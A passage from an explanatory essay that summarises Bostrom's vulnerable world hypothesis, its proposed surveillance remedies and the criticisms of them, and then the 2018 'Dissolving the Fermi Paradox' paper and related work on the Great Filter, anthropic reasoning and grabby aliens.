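His main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret, and if he had kept quiet, they would have discovered it anyway. Governments could have closed physics departments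 and confiscated glass, but some people would have kept the materials, and a few of them would have destroyed cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent was more than a billion people in 2019, and is more than twice the share of humanity that died in both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

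Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake. And people and states have a wide range of motives: many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

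He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the bomb made of glass and metal.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive weapons. This could happen if each nuclear power could wipe out the other's arsenal by attacking first.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, driving and heating could add up to devastation.
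- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden danger that nobody intends. A physics experiment might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter, though Bostrom considers this particular accident extremely unlikely.

The case for taking Type 1 seriously is mostly arithmetic. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would have been more than 7,000 of them in 2018. If only one in a hundred of those had the skill to build the weapon, there would still have been over 70 possible attackers. Whether they could cause enough destruction to pass Bostrom's threshold depends on the weapon. Seventy nuclear bombs might fall short, but one engineered disease that spreads worldwide could pass it.

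### Four possible responses

Humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two offer only limited protection.

Stopping all invention would be almost impossible, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. A vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before an engineered disease than after it. This approach may only delay the danger, though, because some weapons may never have an adequate defence.

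Changing motives would also have a limited effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To see why, suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between one and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Devastation is certain with 1,000 attackers, and halving their number lowers its probability only to 90 per cent, because 500 is nine-tenths of the way from one to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale.

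That leaves policing and governance, which Bostrom thinks could together stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities. Policing individuals would not stop a government from launching a first strike. Global governance could prohibit first strikes and compel reluctant states to police their citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger everyone.

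Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of global GDP to cover the whole world. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government might use it.

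The most troubling part of Bostrom's argument is that states might need to have a surveillance system ready before they know of any danger that justifies it. He argues that waiting for a real black ball could leave governments too little time, because a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within a week of its publication, while a reliable system would take years to build.

### Objections and concessions

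The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom, published his doubts on 16 November 2018 in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He had yet to see any data series supporting the claim, made by people in the technology world, that small groups could do more and more damage. He later added a remark by Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, who had compared how lethal weapons were per dollar. Sandberg found that Kalashnikov rifles and nuclear weapons were about equal, and he saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

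This is reasonable evidence that the world has not been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one discovery that breaks the trend. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of weapons up to 1932. But this also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, since no number of safe inventions can show that the urn contains no black ball. The one-person hacking campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 are closer to the evidence Hanson wanted, though breaking into computers is far less destructive than killing a billion people.

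Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", and that it might be very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less. He thought Bostrom had looked for unfamiliar benefits of governance but not for unfamiliar dangers. In the draft, Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the grounds that people already knew them. In the published article, he added that readers shouldn't take his silence to mean the objections are weak. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection, which was about drawbacks people had not yet thought of.

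The best-known drawback of Bostrom's remedy is that it could bring about the first danger on Dafoe's list, because the sensors and AI that would find a terrorist in a basement would also find a dissident. Dafoe had written that surveillance could entrench authoritarian governments but also prevent "world-destroying technology". He hoped that cryptography might let the authorities search for crimes without reading everyone's data.

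Bostrom counts the loss of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, and this low threshold makes the problem worse. Humanity could recover from such a loss, but perhaps not from a world dictatorship that could see everything. So a small chance of permanent tyranny could outweigh a much larger chance of the disaster the system is meant to prevent. Bostrom argues that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a lot more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions, which seems plausible if they could be sure of getting rid of it later.

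Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022). He argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce existential risk and could even increase it. He also argues that fast and broad technological progress can make a black ball less likely. If he is right about progress, an oppressive world government that held back research could also make a black ball more likely.

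Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", and he calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, but admits that officials might subvert it or that other countries might copy it without the safeguards. His best reply is that a careful system built in calm times could forestall a much worse one built in a panic, which assumes that the safeguards would hold during the panic. His hypothesis also requires less of the world order than one might expect, since it would be enough for one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

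Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. He wants people to count it as one reason for surveillance and global governance, and to give it more weight the more likely they think it is, but he doesn't say that the case for them outweighs the case against. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies. These carry much less risk of tyranny and would be useful even if there is no black ball, but Bostrom warns that they would protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

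## Why an empty sky need not be surprising: the Fermi paradox paper

If some inventions destroy the civilisations that make them, as Bostrom feared, the sky might look much as it does now, with billions of stars and no sign of anyone. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", released in June 2018, the FHI researchers Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler (an engineer) and Toby Ord (a philosopher) examined how much people can infer from this silence. The question was part of FHI's macrostrategy research because some explanations of the silence imply that humanity will not last long.

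The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) write in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that even slow starships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and that the galaxy is roughly 100 times older. If civilisations were at all common, one of them should have had time to get here.

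People who expect many civilisations usually rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961. It estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets.
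- fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable.
- L is the number of years for which they stay detectable.

Suppose ten stars form each year, all have planets, and one in five has a habitable planet. Suppose also that life begins on half of these planets, a tenth of the planets with life produce an intelligent species, and a tenth of those species send signals for 10,000 years. Multiplying these numbers gives 100 civilisations sending signals at any one time. None of these guesses looks extravagant, so it seems strange that we have detected no signals.

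### What a single guess hides

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord thought the mistake was to use one best guess for each factor. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to hold 200 other civilisations or none. The average is 100, but there is a one in two chance that there are none, so an empty galaxy should not be surprising. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post that helped to make the paper known, gives a similar example in which God flips a coin to decide between ten billion alien civilisations and none.

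The paper's toy model multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average and a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty.

The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew a random value for each factor and multiplied them. The average was still 100 civilisations, because a few simulated galaxies were very crowded, but 21.45 per cent of them were empty. A few low draws can empty a galaxy. If three of the nine factors are 0.02 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to less than one.

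### The real calculation

For the real Drake equation, the researchers first collected published estimates of each factor and drew from them at random. Even these estimates, which they considered too optimistic and too confident, gave about a 30 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

They then built a second model from their own view of what scientists know. They gave six of the seven factors a log-uniform distribution, in which every tenfold range is equally likely. Star formation ran from 1 to 100 stars a year. The fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets each ran from 0.1 to 1, the fraction that develop intelligence from 0.001 to 1, and the fraction that become detectable from 0.01 to 1. A civilisation could stay detectable for 100 to 10 billion years.

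The origin of life needed a different treatment, because nobody knows how it happened. The researchers imagined life starting at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a suitable volume V, over a time t. The expected number of origins on a planet is then λVt, and the chance of at least one is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

If λVt is 1, life begins on 63 per cent of habitable planets. If it is 100, life begins on practically all of them, and raising it further makes no difference. But if λVt is one in a trillion, so is fl, and lowering λVt further makes fl smaller still.

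The time available for life to start is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000. The volume is uncertain by more than 20 orders of magnitude, since life might have needed a whole ocean or only pockets of brine in ice. The rate at which life starts is uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude or more. Life might start in almost any warm puddle if chemistry offers an easy route, but if it needed a long chain of molecules to come together in the right order by chance, the wait could be vastly longer than the age of the universe.

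Sandberg and his co-authors gave λVt a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Life is therefore close to universal in half of the draws, but in nearly a third it begins on fewer than one habitable planet in a trillion trillion. The observable universe may hold only about a trillion trillion stars. This uncertainty is almost enough to produce the result by itself. With every other factor at its most optimistic value, the probability of being alone was still 41 per cent for the galaxy and 32 per cent for the observable universe.

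The researchers were less thorough about intelligence. They thought its uncertainty might also span 100 orders of magnitude, but used a range of only three to keep the illustration simple. *SSC Journal Club* picked out one reason for the wider range from the paper's supplement, which is that early life elsewhere might settle on a poor genetic system and never evolve a better one. A system that copies itself too faithfully evolves very slowly, and one that makes too many errors can't support complex organisms.

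Drawing from all seven distributions gave a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of about 0.33. The expected number was below one in 52 per cent of the draws, and the paper treats those draws as cases in which we are alone in the galaxy.

All of this comes before anyone looks at the sky. To take account of the silence, the researchers gave less weight to draws in which humans would probably have noticed somebody. How much less depends on what the silence covers:

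| | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | 52% | 38% |
| After, on the weakest assumption | 53% | 39% |
| After, on the strongest assumption | 99.6% | 85% |

The weakest assumption is that astronomers have checked about 1,000 stars and found nothing. Those stars are such a small part of the galaxy that the result hardly matters, which fits the remark by Mills and colleagues that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by their lack of success. The strongest assumption uses Fermi's own argument, that a civilisation would by now have settled the whole galaxy. An intermediate assumption uses a survey that found no galaxies whose inhabitants had captured much of their starlight. This result raises the probability that we are alone in the Milky Way to 66 per cent.

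The press made the result sound firmer than it was. For example, the full headline of Williams (2018), *New model predicts that we're probably the only advanced civilization*, extended the claim to the observable universe. The paper supports "probably" for the galaxy, though only barely under the weaker assumptions. Extending that to the observable universe requires a strong assumption about how far aliens would spread. The paper's main claim was, more modestly, that an empty sky was never unlikely enough to need a special explanation, given how little anyone knows.

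### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson had proposed a special explanation in the 1990s. He argued that dead matter must pass through many steps to become a civilisation that spreads across the stars, and that at least one step, which he called the Great Filter, must be extremely hard, since no civilisation seems to have completed them all. If the filter lies in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation at humanity's stage destroys itself or otherwise fails to spread. On this reasoning, fossils on Mars would be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are easy.

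The 2018 paper weakens the argument that our failure to detect alien civilizations means ours is likely doomed. That failure is evidence that the product of the factors in the Drake equation is small, but it mostly lowers estimates of the most uncertain factors, which are the early ones, such as the probability that life arises.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chance of passing all the early steps could be any power of ten from 1 down to 10⁻⁹⁹, and the chance of surviving afterwards any power of ten from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. That makes 800 combinations, which we assume are equally likely. If the silence rules out every combination whose product is above 10⁻¹⁰, it removes 52 of them, including every one in which the early steps have a chance of 1, 0.1 or 0.01. But the probability that survival is certain falls only from 12.5 to 12.0 per cent, so people who were optimistic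 about survival beforehand can stay almost as optimistic.

This doesn't show that humanity is safe. A hard step in the past does not protect it from nuclear war or an engineered disease, and the evidence about those dangers doesn't depend on whether aliens exist. The argument also works only while we are much more uncertain about the early steps than about survival. If biologists learned that life and intelligence arise easily, the silence would again be a reason to worry about what comes later.

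### Is the uncertainty really that large?

The most vulnerable part of the calculation is the distribution for the origin of life. The researchers had reasons for making it very wide, but none for choosing exactly 50 orders of magnitude, and the result depends heavily on the width. If the fraction of habitable planets where life begins is instead log-uniform between 1 and 100 per cent, and the other six factors stay the same, the probability of being alone in the galaxy drops to about 20 per cent. Even with every factor at its lowest value, 100 billion galaxies would then contain about 10,000 civilisations, so the chance of being alone in the observable universe disappears.

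The reply is that nobody knows enough chemistry to justify the 1 per cent minimum. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the oceans formed, but that may not mean it starts easily, because if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, quantified this selection effect. They used the dates of four transitions on the way to humans (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each would normally take. Their starting assumptions gave a 39 per cent probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than one in a trillion chance of completing all four in time. Taking the dates into account reduced that 39 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

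The dates rule out very fast transitions but not very slow ones. If a transition normally takes a trillion years, the rare planets that complete the series must still do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, so their inhabitants will see dates much like Earth's. How much weight to give extremely slow rates therefore depends on the starting assumptions, and the authors admitted that their upper limit was arbitrary. They said that finding a second, independent origin of life would change their minds, because it would show that life isn't extraordinarily rare.

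Mills and colleagues doubt that there were such improbable steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable, above all by building up oxygen. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first success may have prevented any others. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had captured a photosynthesising bacterium only once, until they recognised a second case in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the older view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen, and more than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates that give a planet less than a one in a trillion chance of intelligence. On present evidence, the early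 steps remain uncertain enough for the 2018 argument to work.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew no special conclusion from the fact that humans exist. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, a possible world becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it. In the example with either 200 other civilisations or none, adding humanity makes 201 civilisations in the first case and one in the second. If civilisations are about the same size, the rule changes the odds that other civilisations exist from even to 201 to 1 in favour.

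This is a serious objection, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the assumption would greatly undermine their result. They answer that the assumption has absurd consequences, since it makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before anyone does any astronomy, and favours any bizarre theory that posits enough observers. But philosophers have not settled the matter, and Ord himself later used the assumption in a study of expanding civilisations (Olson and Ord, 2021).

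Even under this rule, the silence makes a crowded galaxy unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about distant galaxies whose inhabitants have not had time to get here. Together, the rule and the silence favour the hypothesis that civilisations are about as common as they can be without any having reached Earth. Humanity could then be alone in the Milky Way but not in the universe. The rule also revives the gloomy view of the Great Filter, because a universe in which many civilisations reach humanity's stage and then fail would contain many observers like us.

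Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reached a similar picture of the universe with a different argument in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assumed that intelligence requires several very unlikely steps. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, which makes humans seem strangely early.

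The group proposes that "grabby" aliens are filling the universe, and that new civilisations can arise only in places they haven't yet taken. Anyone who finds an empty sky must therefore have come early. In the model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, with about one for every million galaxies. Humans don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so they arrive soon after they first become visible. Humanity's descendants might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

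Quiet civilisations, which never expand, could be more common. But the model would predict that even one other had ever existed in the Milky Way only if they outnumbered grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. Hanson and colleagues therefore agree with the 2018 paper that humanity could easily be alone in its galaxy, but they think humanity is very unlikely to be alone in the universe. They reached these conclusions without the self-indication assumption. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, they implicitly used its main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist.

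The argument for grabby aliens depends heavily on red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last longest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also asked why humans don't live around one, and concluded that something must make red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than Earth. Hanson and colleagues think life could take many different paths, including on ocean worlds, and doubt that nearly all red dwarf planets are barren. If nearly all of them are barren, humans are not so early, and there is much less reason to believe in grabby aliens.
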